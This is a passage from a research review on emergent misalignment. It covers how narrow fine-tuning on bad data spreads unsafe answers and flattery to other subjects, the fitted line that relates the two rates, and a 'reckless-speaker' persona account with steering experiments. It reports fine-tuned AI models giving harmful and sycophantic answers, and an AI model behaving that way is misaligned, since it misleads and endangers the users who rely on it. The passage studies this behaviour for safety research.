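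where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, and α and β depend on the pair of subjects. With α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, for example, a rate of 50% inside the subject would go with 31% outside it, and 90% with 61%. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line on four models and predicted the fifth, it typically explained 67% of the variance for unsafe answers and 94% for flattery.

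The line has to be measured for each pair of subjects, so it cannot be used to predict behaviour on an untested subject. It does show that some behaviours spread more evenly than others. Flattery appeared almost as often outside the training subject as inside it, as a general trait would, while unsafe answers spread less evenly. Changing the weight penalty or the size of low-rank updates hardly altered β for unsafe answers, but training only the last three layers lowered it. The tangent kernel compares inputs only through the trainable weights, so it allows for such a change, but it did not predict that training only later layers would reduce the spread.

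Similarity in learned features has therefore predicted, before fine-tuning and with moderate success, which questions and contexts will change. Surface similarity predicted worse behaviour on familiar formats but did not explain most of the variation. Zhang and colleagues also report that the original model's activity on a question explains 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores after training, and that different training data produce different patterns of failure. Neither result would occur if fine-tuning had given the model a uniform trait.

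Researchers have mostly used the persona account to explain known results, but they have also used it to make some predictions. Nadaf extracted the reckless-speaker directions before fine-tuning, and adding them to the untouched model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. He also spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects instead of one, and misalignment increased by more than combining the separately trained changes could explain. Under simple dilution, each subject would contribute less. But if the model infers an author, harmful answers in several subjects are stronger evidence that the author is generally reckless, because they rule out someone who is only bad at medicine.

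This behaviour does not make the fine-tuned models goal-directed in the sense defined for agents. Betley and colleagues describe it as diffuse and not directed at a goal, and a character can give harmful answers on many subjects without pursuing any outcome across them.
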